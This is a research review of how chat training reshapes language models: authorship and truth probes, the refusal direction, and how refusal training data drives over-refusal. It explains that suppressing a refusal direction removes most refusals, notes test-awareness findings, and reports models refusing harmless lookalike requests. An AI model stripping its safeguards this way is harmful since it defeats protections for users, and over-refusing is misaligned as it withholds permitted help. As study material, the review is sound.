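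He measured performance with d' ("d-prime"), which comes from the psychology of perception. For each text, take log P("AI") − log P("human") as the strength of the model's leaning towards "AI". Then draw one AI text and one human text at random, and let A be the probability that the leaning is stronger for the AI text. The measure is

d' = √2 × z(A),

where z converts a probability into standard deviations of the normal distribution. A value of 0 means the model orders half of the pairs correctly, 1 means 76%, and a negative value means that it orders most pairs the wrong way round. Because only the order matters, a model that answers "human" every time can still have a high d'.

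The table shows the median d' of probes and the range of the six models' answers to the same plain prompt.

| Texts | Probes | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 chat messages, cut to 25 words | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 | −0.19 |
| 103 newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.42 |
| 238 textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 | −0.41 |

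The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the answers mostly did not, even before post-training. Post-training lowered the d' of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size from a d' of 0 would reduce the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50% to about 40%.

The decline is an average and does not hold for every model and text. Two of the six models hardly changed, and only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type declined under all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried. Users would rarely notice the decline, because in 23 of the 36 conditions with the plain prompt, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The change was mostly in how strongly the model leaned toward an answer.

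Most of the post-trained models were more likely to label a chat message as AI-written if it had longer words, more nouns or a more formal style. But the AI messages had been written by current models in the style of a group chat, and they used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, though he did not test this. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved most models, but in all five comparisons the post-trained model still did worse than its base model.

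Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should shift an ideal judge's log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. These larger shifts arose partly because the post-trained models' log-odds were more extreme in general. The entropy neurons did not explain this kind of difference in confidence.

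### When post-training repairs an answer

On another task, post-training had the opposite effect. Laubrock asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Probes on the base models' activations at the end of the prompt scored the maximum d' of 4.54 in all six models, but the answers varied greatly:

| Model | Answers, base | After SFT | Fully post-trained |
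|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | not released | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | not released | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | not released | 4.54 |

In the first four models, the base model's activations encoded whether the statement was true, but its answers made little or no use of that information. Post-training largely or completely fixed the answers. The Gemma figures are less certain, because the base versions gave only 18–32% of their probability to "True" and "False" combined. The base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 already used the information in their answers. Laubrock presumes that instruction-like text in their pre-training had taught them to handle such questions.

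Post-training changed the answers much less on affirmative statements about varied facts. For these statements, the answers from the base versions of most models were already nearly as good as the probes' predictions, so the models represented little information that their answers didn't use. This fits the idea that chat data does more to help a model use the information it represents than to add to that information.

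But the representation of truth did change for negated statements. Laubrock trained a probe on simple affirmative statements and applied it to negated ones. In base OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe tended to classify true negated statements as false and false ones as true, with d' values of −1.28 and −1.43. It apparently detected whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not". After SFT, a probe trained in the same way had d' values of +0.69 for OLMo 2 and +3.05 for Apertus. Du and colleagues' tests of the truth direction could have missed such a change, because none of their six sets consisted of negated statements.

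### The stage and place of the change

For authorship, most of the change came during SFT. On the textbook summaries, d' in OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT and ended at −0.44 after preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In Apertus it fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during SFT and then stayed there. One exception was OLMo 3 Instruct, where d' on the chat messages fell only during preference tuning. The repair of negated statements in OLMo 2 and Apertus also came during SFT.

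The weights responsible for the authorship change were in the early layers. On the textbook summaries, d' was −0.50 when the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the SFT model and the rest from the base model, and 0.59 when the two were swapped. Both values lie outside the range between the two intact models, so combining layers from different models has effects of its own and the exact sizes mean little, but the lower layers clearly mattered more than the upper ones. For negated statements, the important weights were mainly in layers 9 to 16.

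In both tasks, the positions after the text or statement carried the change from the middle of the network onwards, but the models differed in earlier layers. In OLMo 2, the activations of the text itself never carried the authorship change, but the statement's activations did carry the repair of negation. Laubrock replaced only the base model's layer-12 activations for the statement with the SFT model's, which produced 82% of the repair. This still produced 75% when the statement came before the question, where the statement's activations could not depend on the task. In the other three models, the statement's activations produced at most 19–45% of the repair.

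These results partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis. For authorship, a probe trained on the base model's activations for the text usually worked almost as well on the post-trained model, although many of these probes scored too close to perfect to reveal a small change. But SFT changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated sentence, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation. The authorship change depended on weights near the beginning of the network, so it was not superficial in the sense of affecting only the last steps before the answer.

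### What 2,000 labelled examples did

Laubrock suspected that the direction of the change depends on whether the chat data contains valid examples of a judgment. He searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true or false, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. This matches his results, but the search could have missed unusually worded requests, and the repair may have come from other material, such as mathematical reasoning.

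He therefore fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from its original SFT data plus 1,994 judgments about German news articles, and he varied the labels on these judgments between runs. The AI-written articles came from Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The table gives the d' of the answers, averaged over three runs.

| Added examples | Unseen news | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
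|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Labels that call the more formal texts AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| The same texts with a question about their topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on the correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and textbook summaries, including texts from other AI models, but made the answers on chat messages worse than chance. Probes could detect authorship about as well after this training as before. On the newspaper segments, their d' was 3.14 in the base model and between 2.93 and 3.14 in the fine-tuned ones. So the added examples had mostly taught the model to use information it already had.

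The failure on chat messages supports this explanation. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model to recognise AI-written news, then applied it to the chat messages. The probe tended to score human-written messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, because the features that mark AI news do not mark AI chat. The model's answers to individual messages correlated with the probe's scores at 0.68 after training with correct labels, and at 0.04 after training with random labels. Classifiers that used only word sequences (0.32) or character sequences (0.43) from the same news articles predicted the answers less well.

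The experiment shows that a small part of the chat data can determine whether a model's judgments are right or wrong, but it does not explain the original decline in OLMo 2. The run without added judgments scored −0.06 on the newspaper segments, whereas the official SFT checkpoint scored −0.54. Laubrock used only about 2% of the original conversations and a restricted form of fine-tuning, so the decline could come from the data he left out or from the official checkpoint's fuller training.

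### A task on which the probe improved too

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested OLMo 2 7B on recalling information from the prompt. Each prompt pairs several names with one-word tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about which task belongs to one of the names. The pairings are new each time, so answering requires no stored facts.

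| Checkpoint | Recall failures per 400 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 194 |
| After SFT | 58 |
| After preference tuning | 49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48 |

Nearly all the improvement came with SFT. The accuracy of a probe for the correct task also rose during SFT, from 78.7% to 95.3%, then levelled off. In Laubrock's experiment, the probes had stayed about the same while the answers changed. Here both improved, so SFT may have given the model a better representation of the pairings and also made it better at using that representation to answer. The model's own accuracy rose from 51.5% to 85.5%, about twice as much as the probe's, which suggests that a better representation was not the only cause.

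Alternatively, the base model may have represented the pairings just as well, but in a form harder for a simple probe to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha say their comparison does not establish at which stage the representation formed. They tested one model family and did not release the raw results with the paper, so their results are weaker evidence than Laubrock's copying experiments.

### What a probe can and cannot show

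A successful probe does not show that the model uses a property, and it may detect something just as easy to recover from the input. In Laubrock's authorship test, a classifier that counted words did at least as well as the probes, so the probes were probably detecting ordinary vocabulary and style. Negated statements are a better test of what the model computes, because their truth depends on combining a fact with the word "not".

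If a probe finds the correct answer when the model answers wrongly, that also does not show that the model lost the information between the probed activation and the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose the correct answer is either 0 or 1, and the final activation is equal to it. The model always gives the answer "0" a score of 0. It gives the answer "1" a score of −2 when the correct answer is 0, and −1 when it is 1. The model therefore always answers "0", and a probe on the activation is right every time the model is wrong. But the score for "1" also reveals the correct answer, so the information reached the scores, and a different threshold for choosing "1" would correct the model's answers.

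They looked for such a loss in Pythia-1.4B, an older base model, by comparing a classifier that used the final activation with one that used only the scores of the possible answers. On 193 errors late in pre-training, they detected no advantage for the classifier that used the activation. Laubrock's d' avoids the threshold problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the counterexample, d' would be at its maximum, so his negative d' values can't be due to a badly placed threshold.

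A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a probe on a base version of OLMo 3, and its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of probes retrained at each step fell only to 0.792, so some of the apparent loss occurred because the original probe was outdated.

### What a model can put into words

A model may also represent something, and even act on it, without being able to report it. Laubrock cites a 2026 study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues that identified a small set of representations a model can put into words, and reports that post-training shapes this set. Chat training could therefore change what a model can report about its own processing without changing the processing much.

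The link between a model's activations and its words can be loose, as shown by evidence on whether models mention that they are being tested. In Olmo 3, SFT strengthened the direction in the activations that separates test prompts from ordinary requests. Heidari and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 check the model's responses to an honesty test for signs that it had noticed the test. After SFT, the share of responses with any sign rose from 0.5% to 3.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the 32-billion one. But nearly all of the additional signs were weak or ambiguous, and explicit ones became rarer in both models. Across prompts, the strength of the direction barely predicted whether a response contained a sign. Adding the direction to the activations did make such signs more common, so it can influence what the model writes.

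Training after SFT can also make a model's written reasoning more useful without making the underlying information easier for a probe to recover. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied how Olmo 3 Instruct 7B adds multi-digit numbers. Probes recovered the carried digits about equally well after SFT and after reinforcement learning. But when Dalton gave each checkpoint's written reasoning to the others, reasoning written after reinforcement learning led to more correct answers than reasoning written after SFT or preference tuning.

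## Whether refusal begins in pre-training or in chat data

A model makes a safety refusal when it declines a request because the request is harmful. Several base models refuse many harmful requests without any chat training, although at least one hardly refuses at all. In 2024, researchers commonly assumed that models learn safety refusal only in fine-tuning, since a base model just continues text and most web pages don't show an assistant turning someone down. If that assumption is right, chat data adds a new behaviour instead of helping the model use what it already represents. Researchers also disagree about whether base and chat models refuse by the same internal mechanism.

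### The refusal direction

Most of this work relies on a method from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and calculated

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

They did this at every layer and at every template token after the request, then kept the candidate direction that affected refusals most. Strengthening or suppressing this direction changes whether a model refuses. With it strengthened, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

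Arditi and colleagues state that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but they also checked whether the refusal direction exists before fine-tuning. They ran four chat models and their base versions on harmful and harmless requests and compared each model's activation at the last token with the chat model's refusal direction. In the base models too, the similarity was high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The researchers take this to suggest that safety training uses a direction the base model already has.

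However, harmful and harmless requests differ in two ways for a chat model, because it recognises the harmful ones as harmful and is about to refuse them. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A base model that recognised harmful requests but had no tendency to refuse them would still pass the test. The result therefore shows that base models distinguish harmful from harmless requests, which they probably need to do anyway to predict text about crime or weapons, but not that they have a mechanism for refusing.

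### Base models that refuse

Later in 2024, a team of interpretability researchers measured refusals in three base models and their chat versions: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion), and the original LLaMA (7 billion), whose chat version is Vicuna. They used 100 harmful requests and counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%.

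The team then used 32 pairs of requests to calculate a refusal direction from each base model and each chat model. Strengthening either direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests and also refuse harmless ones. Suppressing the direction removed nearly all refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, as it does in chat models. The researchers concluded that chat training strengthens a mechanism that these two base models already use.

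The researchers used the original LLaMA (LLaMA 1) to check whether the refusals came from ChatGPT's answers, since LLaMA 1's developers collected their web text before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Strengthening LLaMA 1's own direction often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't do the task. They resemble knowledge refusals, where a model declines because it lacks the knowledge, more than safety refusals. One of the researchers guesses that they are common because people online often apologise for not knowing how to help.

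Suppressing the refusal direction did not stop base LLaMA 1 from refusing. Vicuna stopped refusing when its own direction was suppressed, but not when LLaMA 1's was. So chat training may have changed the mechanism more in this pair than in the other two. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the request, so its age may not explain the difference.

Readers of the results objected that these refusals could come from the instruction data in Qwen's pre-training or from the safety filter on Gemma 2's corpus. A filter could remove text in which someone complies with a harmful request, which would make refusals relatively more common. The same doubt applies to *MLLMEraser* (2025), which gives a single example of the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B refusing to write a false product review.

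In reply, one of the original researchers tested Pythia 12B, an older base model with a public training corpus. It refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. This supports the claim that base models can refuse without training on text from modern chatbots, but the rate is far below the 48% average.

### A direction that transfers mostly one way

Du and colleagues found that post-training changes a model's direction for refusal, though it hardly changes the direction for truth. The refusal direction in base Llama 3.1 8B had a very low cosine similarity to those in Meta's Instruct version and in a version trained only with SFT. The base model refused 21% of 100 harmful requests and 1% of 100 harmless ones, while the Instruct version refused 98% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones.

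The researchers then tested whether the base model's direction works in the post-trained models. The table shows how often the models refused harmless requests when the researchers added a direction to their activations.

| Post-trained model | No change | Its own direction added | Base model's direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
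| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. Like the 2024 team, they found that a chat model's refusal direction works in its base model. But they also found that the base model's direction works poorly in the chat model.

These two findings can both hold without any change in how a model represents refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has two entries, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, and that both models average (0, 0) on harmless requests. The chat model detects and refuses every harmful request, so its average on those requests is (1, 1), and so is its refusal direction. The base model uses the same two entries and also detects every harmful request, but it refuses only one in five. Its refusal direction is therefore (1, 0.2), which mostly represents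 harmfulness. Adding the chat direction to the base model raises the refusal entry by 1, which will probably cause a refusal. Adding the base direction to the chat model raises that entry by only 0.2, which probably won't.

This can't be the whole explanation for Llama, because the two directions in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.83, which is not low. The researchers also took each model's direction from the token position where it was most effective, which was the last token for the Instruct model but the fourth from the end for the base model. The base model may still have been processing the request at that position, so the comparison mixes a difference between models with a difference between positions. The two models also received different templates.

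Du and colleagues also added each direction at its original length, whereas the 2024 team adjusted the strength. If a base model's direction is correct but short, adding it at its original length will have too little effect and the direction will seem not to transfer, which may have happened in Qwen. Suppression does not depend on the direction's length, and suppressing the base direction in Qwen's chat model cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%. Suppressing the chat model's own direction cut them to 4%. The drop to 13% fits the earlier conclusion that the two versions of Qwen share much of the mechanism, although Du and colleagues count it as poor transfer.

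Gemma is better evidence that chat training changes something. The base and chat directions both came from the last token, and the templates were nearly the same. The chat model's refusal rate was 98% normally, 87% with the base model's direction suppressed, and 0% with its own direction suppressed. The 2024 results for Gemma show that the chat direction also works in the base model, so the two models have something in common. But the base model's direction captures little of what makes the chat model refuse.

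The result for the SFT version of Llama is harder to explain. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT leaves a model prone to refuse and that preference tuning later reduces this tendency. But the SFT model and Meta's Instruct model were trained separately from the same base model, on different data, so comparing them does not show how preference tuning changes an SFT model.

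The SFT model's own direction made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests. So the same direction works in two models trained separately from one base model, although the base model's direction fails in one of them. Both models may have built on something in the base model that the base model's own refusal direction doesn't capture. Or their training data may have contained similar refusals, so that training produced the same direction in both.

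### Refusal across the OLMo 2 checkpoints

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) gave 60 harmful requests to the published checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, from the base model through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning. WildGuard, a language model that classifies responses, identified the refusals. The base model refused hardly any of the requests, while every later checkpoint refused nearly all of them.

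The refusal direction had almost no effect in the base model but affected refusals in the SFT model. The direction hardly changed after SFT, but its effect grew in later checkpoints. In this model, supervised examples seem to have established both the behaviour and the direction, and later training made refusals depend more on that direction.

Du and colleagues found a similar difference for Llama. With its own refusal direction suppressed, the SFT version still refused 79% of harmful requests, while Meta's Instruct version refused 1%. A model trained only with SFT may therefore have other ways of refusing that this direction does not capture, though the two Llama versions could also differ because they were trained on different data.

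Labunets calls the comparison of checkpoints descriptive because the stages differ in their data, objectives and number of updates. He does not rule out another refusal mechanism in the base model. His measure would have trouble detecting one, because it is how far the refusal rate falls when the direction is suppressed, and the base model hardly refuses to begin with. Strengthening the SFT model's direction in the base model would be a more informative test. If the base model then declined requests in coherent sentences, it would already have the later steps that turn this signal into a refusal.

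### Why the results differ

| Base model | Harmful requests | Method of counting | Refused by base model | Refused by chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, LLaMA 1 7B | 100, JailbreakBench | Opening phrases | 48% on average | 90% on average |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100, AdvBench | Opening phrases | 21% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 60, AdvBench | Judgment by a model | Hardly any | Nearly all |

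Prompt wording has the largest measured effect. Pythia's 13% refusal rate came from a plain prompt that labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the researcher put Vicuna's standard introduction before the request, Pythia refused every harmful request, though many of the refusals were incompetent. The introduction describes the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite and does not mention safety. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. One reader remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". This follows from the persona selection model, since the prompt establishes which character the model continues.

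The prompt's wording could also help explain OLMo 2's low refusal rate. If Labunets used the chat template with the base checkpoint, the model may have refused less often because the template was unfamiliar. Du and colleagues wrote a template for each base model and chose the wording that gave the best output.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that matching answers against a list of phrases detects stock refusals but not whether an answer is coherent or harmful. Du and colleagues' list includes "I don't" and "I am not", so an answer that begins "I don't know how to make one" counts as a refusal. It also misses refusals that a base model words unusually. Stray matches can't account for most of Llama's 21%, because only 1% of its answers to harmless requests matched. Answers that claim ignorance might account for more of it,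 since people are more likely to say they don't know how to build a bomb than how to bake a cake. A judge such as WildGuard classifies the answer as a whole, so its results may differ in such cases.

With 100 requests, an observed refusal rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 14–30%. If Pythia's 13% also came from 100 requests, its range is about 8–21%, so the difference between these two models could be due to chance. The difference between Llama 3.1 and LLaMA 1 is too large to be due to chance.

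Size explains little of the pattern. Pythia, with 12 billion parameters, refused much less often than LLaMA 1, with 7 billion. Llama 3.1 is about as large as LLaMA 1 and far more capable, yet it refused less than half as often. A very small model may fail to stay in the role of an assistant, which could have affected OLMo 2 1B. However, no one has used the same prompts to compare base models of several sizes trained on the same text.

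Assistant text in the pre-training corpus does not explain the refusal rates alone either. LLaMA 1 refused often although it was not trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Llama 3.1 refused less often although its web text is more recent. Assistant text probably does affect how refusals are worded, because the newer Qwen and Gemma base models often refused in words much like a chat model's, and LLaMA 1 did not. Maini and colleagues found that filtering alone made a model slightly less safe, which counts against the filtering explanation, but this is weak evidence about base models because they tested the model after SFT.

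Pre-training on human writing is probably enough to make some base models refuse some harmful requests when the prompt presents them as assistants. An and colleagues' response-only models are consistent with this. They refused some unsafe requests before the researchers added refusals to the training data, although the original responses may have contained a few. However, no base model has been shown to refuse nearly every harmful request while answering harmless ones when given a plain prompt. OLMo 2 1B gained this ability during SFT. SFT may strengthen an existing refusal mechanism in some models and build a new one in others. The best evidence for strengthening comes from Qwen 1.5, but its pre-training may have included chat data.

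### An experiment that would decide

Researchers would have to pre-train several copies of a model on corpora that differ in only one part to separate these explanations. The baseline corpus would consist of human writing from before ChatGPT's release, with no instruction data and no quality filter trained on chatbot answers. Each of the other corpora would change one thing and keep the same number of tokens.

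| Pre-training corpus | If its base model refuses more than the basic one |
|---|---|
| Basic corpus plus chatbot conversations without refusals | Learning the assistant's role is enough to increase refusals |
| The same conversations plus chatbot refusals | The model learns refusals from the chatbot text itself |
| Basic corpus with unsafe pages replaced by safe ones | Filtering makes refusals relatively more likely |

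If the model trained on the basic corpus already refused as often as the others, human writing would be enough to teach refusal. For the corpus with refusals, the researchers could use dialogues like those in RefuseWeb, which Maini and colleagues made from harmful web pages.

All the base models would receive the same requests in several wordings: a plain question, a dialogue with an assistant, the same dialogue with an introduction that calls the assistant polite, and a dialogue with a less scrupulous character. If changing the wording affected the refusal rate more than changing the corpus, differences in prompts would explain much of the present disagreement. People or a carefully checked judge would sort the answers into safety refusals, refusals from inability, compliance and nonsense. The tests would also include harmless tasks that the models can't do, to measure how often they decline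 for lack of ability.

The researchers would then fine-tune each base model on two versions of the same chat data, one with refusals and one without. To find a direction for refusal itself, they would compare harmful requests that a model refuses with equally harmful ones that it answers. Unlike the usual definition of the direction, this comparison holds harmfulness roughly constant. They would use the same template, token position and strength in every model, and test each direction in the base model and its fine-tuned versions.

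If the same direction controlled refusals before and after fine-tuning, chat data would have strengthened an existing mechanism. If a working direction appeared only after training on refusals, and strengthening it in the base model had no effect, chat data would have created the mechanism. If the direction started to work even after fine-tuning without refusals, learning to answer as an assistant would have activated a tendency from pre-training. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* suggests tracking the representation of harmfulness through SFT and reinforcement learning. Tracking the refusal direction as well would show whether a model learns to recognise harm before it learns to refuse harmful requests.

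Parts of this experiment have been done. Li and colleagues changed only the pre-training text and tested the base models directly, but they added safety labels and hints rather than examples of refusal. They also counted harmful completions rather than refusals, and an off-topic completion can be harmless without being a refusal. Maini and colleagues added refusals, but when they compared corpora, they tested the models after SFT and further fine-tuning.

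A well-funded laboratory could afford the full design. Training two models on each of the four corpora would cost about $280,000, based on the cost per model that Tice and colleagues reported for 6.9 billion parameters. Repeating the experiment at 1 billion parameters would add much less to the cost and would show whether model size affects the result.

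## How the choice of refusal examples shapes what a model refuses

Developers can change which requests a model refuses by changing the refusals in its chat data. They decide how many refusals to include, whether to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, how to word the refusals and when to train on them. A choice that makes a model safer can also make it refuse harmless requests more often, so experiments have to measure both effects.

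### The number of refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Federico Bianchi and colleagues mixed refusals of harmful requests into ordinary instruction data. Their main result, as summarised by Lu, Xu and colleagues in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), was that making refusals about 5% of the examples was often enough for models to respond safely to about 95% of harmful requests. Olmo 3's Instruct data has almost the same share of safety examples, 5.1%.

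Lu and colleagues repeated the method on newer base models with 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca and 1,000 refusals written by GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B then responded safely to 95% of harmful requests and Llama-3-8B to 93%, but the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B to only 72%. All three models also refused more than 20% of XSTest, a hand-written set of 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B refused 66% of OR-Bench, a larger set of such requests generated by a language model. A 5% share of refusals in the training data therefore still makes most models decline openly harmful requests, but it can also make them refuse many harmless ones.

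Adding more refusals to the training data can make a model refuse more harmless requests without making it safer. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, then repeated the training with up to 2,048 safety examples. With 256, the model already complied with at most 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, which left little room to improve safety. When each safety example was a bare refusal, the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model answered fell from 46% with 256 examples to 18% with 2,048. When each example instead explained the danger without saying that the assistant would not help, the share barely changed, from 65% with 256 examples to 67% with 1,024.

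### Harmless requests that look harmful

Training a model to refuse one request also changes its response to others, because the same weights process them all. To describe this, Lu and colleagues use an approximation for the first token of a response. In simplified form, if x is a request in the training data and x′ is another request,

change in log P(refusal | x′) ≈ K(x′, x) × effect of the training step on x.

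K measures how much weight changes that affect the model's first token after x also affect its first token after x′. Suppose K is 1 for the harmful request itself, 0.8 for a harmless lookalike and 0.1 for an unrelated request (these numbers are invented). A training step that raises the log-probability of refusing the harmful request by 0.5 would then raise the log-probability of refusing the lookalike by 0.4 and the unrelated request by 0.05.

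The researchers estimated K for 25 harmful requests, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary requests. K between harmful requests and lookalikes was high in the base model and stayed high throughout SFT, so training on refusals alone did not teach the model to separate the two. Refusal training also had some effect on ordinary requests. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the estimated probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10% in the early and middle parts of training.

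One way to reduce refusals of harmless requests is to train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. A question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) shares words with a question about killing a person, so training a model to answer the first and refuse the second should make it rely on something other than the word "kill". Lu and colleagues added the XSTest requests to their SFT data in this way, but it helped less than one might expect. The three models still answered only 74–84% of those same requests, perhaps because the requests made up only 250 of more than 21,000 examples.

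The paper's own method, contrastive refinement, trains the model to separate harmless requests from harmful ones before it learns to refuse. It uses the 250 harmless XSTest requests and 500 harmful ones, without responses. The training loss compares activations at a middle layer, pulling requests from the same group together and pushing requests from different groups apart. The push is stronger for pairs that are hard to separate. The layers above stay frozen during this stage, and ordinary SFT with refusals follows. The table compares the results on three sets of lookalikes that supplied none of the training requests.

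| Model and training | OR-Bench answered | OKTest answered | PHTest answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Answer quality (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals | 72% | 75% | 75% | 72% | 50.0% |
| with lookalikes in SFT | 69% | 76% | 75% | 77% | 50.1% |
| with contrastive refinement | 83% | 86% | 86% | 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusals | 34% | 87% | 80% | 95% | 50.0% |
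| with lookalikes in SFT | 53% | 85% | 83% | 95% | 49.9% |
| with contrastive refinement | 71% | 94% | 91% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusals | 59% | 89% | 85% | 93% | 50.0% |
| with lookalikes in SFT | 59% | 87% | 85% | 91% | 49.7% |
| with contrastive refinement | 85% | 92% | 90% | 91% | 46.0% |

Contrastive refinement reduced over-refusal in all three models and changed safety scores by no more than two points in the larger two. But GPT-4o-mini rated those two models' answers to ordinary requests worse than answers from the models trained on refusals alone. Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, fell from 45% to 39%. Lu and colleagues expect some loss of this kind because nothing in the contrastive stage is designed to preserve what the model knows.

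Lu and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so their shares of requests answered are probably somewhat too high for every method. Kim and Kim show how much the grading method affects such figures. They had a language model grade one set of responses to XSTest's harmless requests under two sets of criteria. It counted 81% of the requests as answered under lenient criteria and 71% under strict criteria, which exclude evasive answers. Human graders counted 74%.

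### What a refusal says

Of the 2,163 responses in Bianchi and colleagues' data, 1,922 begin with a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", and then explain the danger. Kim and Kim had a language model rewrite 256 of these, changing one feature at a time, then fine-tuned base models on each version along with the same 1,024 ordinary examples. They tested each model on 550 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the table shows how many it answered under the strict criteria.

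| Safety responses in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then explanation | 40% | 52% | 48% | 47% |
| Explanation, then statement | 56% | 60% | 55% | 63% |
| Statement only | 46% | 55% | 54% | 42% |
| Explanation only | 65% | 76% | 68% | 71% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 75% | 84% | 73% | 76% |
| Explanation in general terms | 63% | 75% | 58% | 67% |

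Removing the statement increased the share of lookalikes that the models answered by 20 to 25 percentage points. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the version of Llama trained on statements and explanations apologised and warned of possible harm, while the version trained on explanations alone gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the second version replied that it was illegal and dangerous, and gave no instructions. The models in the table complied with at most 8% of the harmful requests in either of two sets. On four tougher tests, which include requests worded to get around safety training, models trained on explanations alone were about as safe as those trained on both statements and explanations.

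Response length does not explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut each explanation to its first sentence, making it about as long as a bare refusal statement, the four models still answered 66–74% of the lookalikes. The pattern also held for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which answered 52% after training on statements with explanations and 71% after training on explanations alone.

An explanation that names the requested action worked better than a general one. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" is a likely response only to a request about counterfeiting, so the model has to use the content of the request to predict it. "I'm sorry" is the right opening for every harmful request, so a model can predict it from a single risky word. To test whether models do this, Kim and Kim replaced each word of a request in turn with a neutral filler and measured the change in the model's uncertainty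 about its first token. They then inspected the words with the largest effect in 79 XSTest requests. After training on explanations alone, these words were meaningful parts of the request in 78 cases. After training with statements such as "I'm sorry", they were isolated risky words in 48 cases and meaningful parts in only 7.

Training with statements also makes a model commit itself early. Kim and Kim measured the entropy of the first token,

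H = −Σ p log p, with the sum over all possible first tokens,

which is 0 when the model is certain which token comes first. On harmful requests, Llama's average entropy was 0.04 after training with statements and 1.11 after training on explanations alone. On XSTest's harmless requests the values were 0.25 and 0.84. A response that begins "I'm sorry" will almost certainly go on to refuse, whereas one that begins "Blowing up a balloon" can still become either a warning or a set of instructions.

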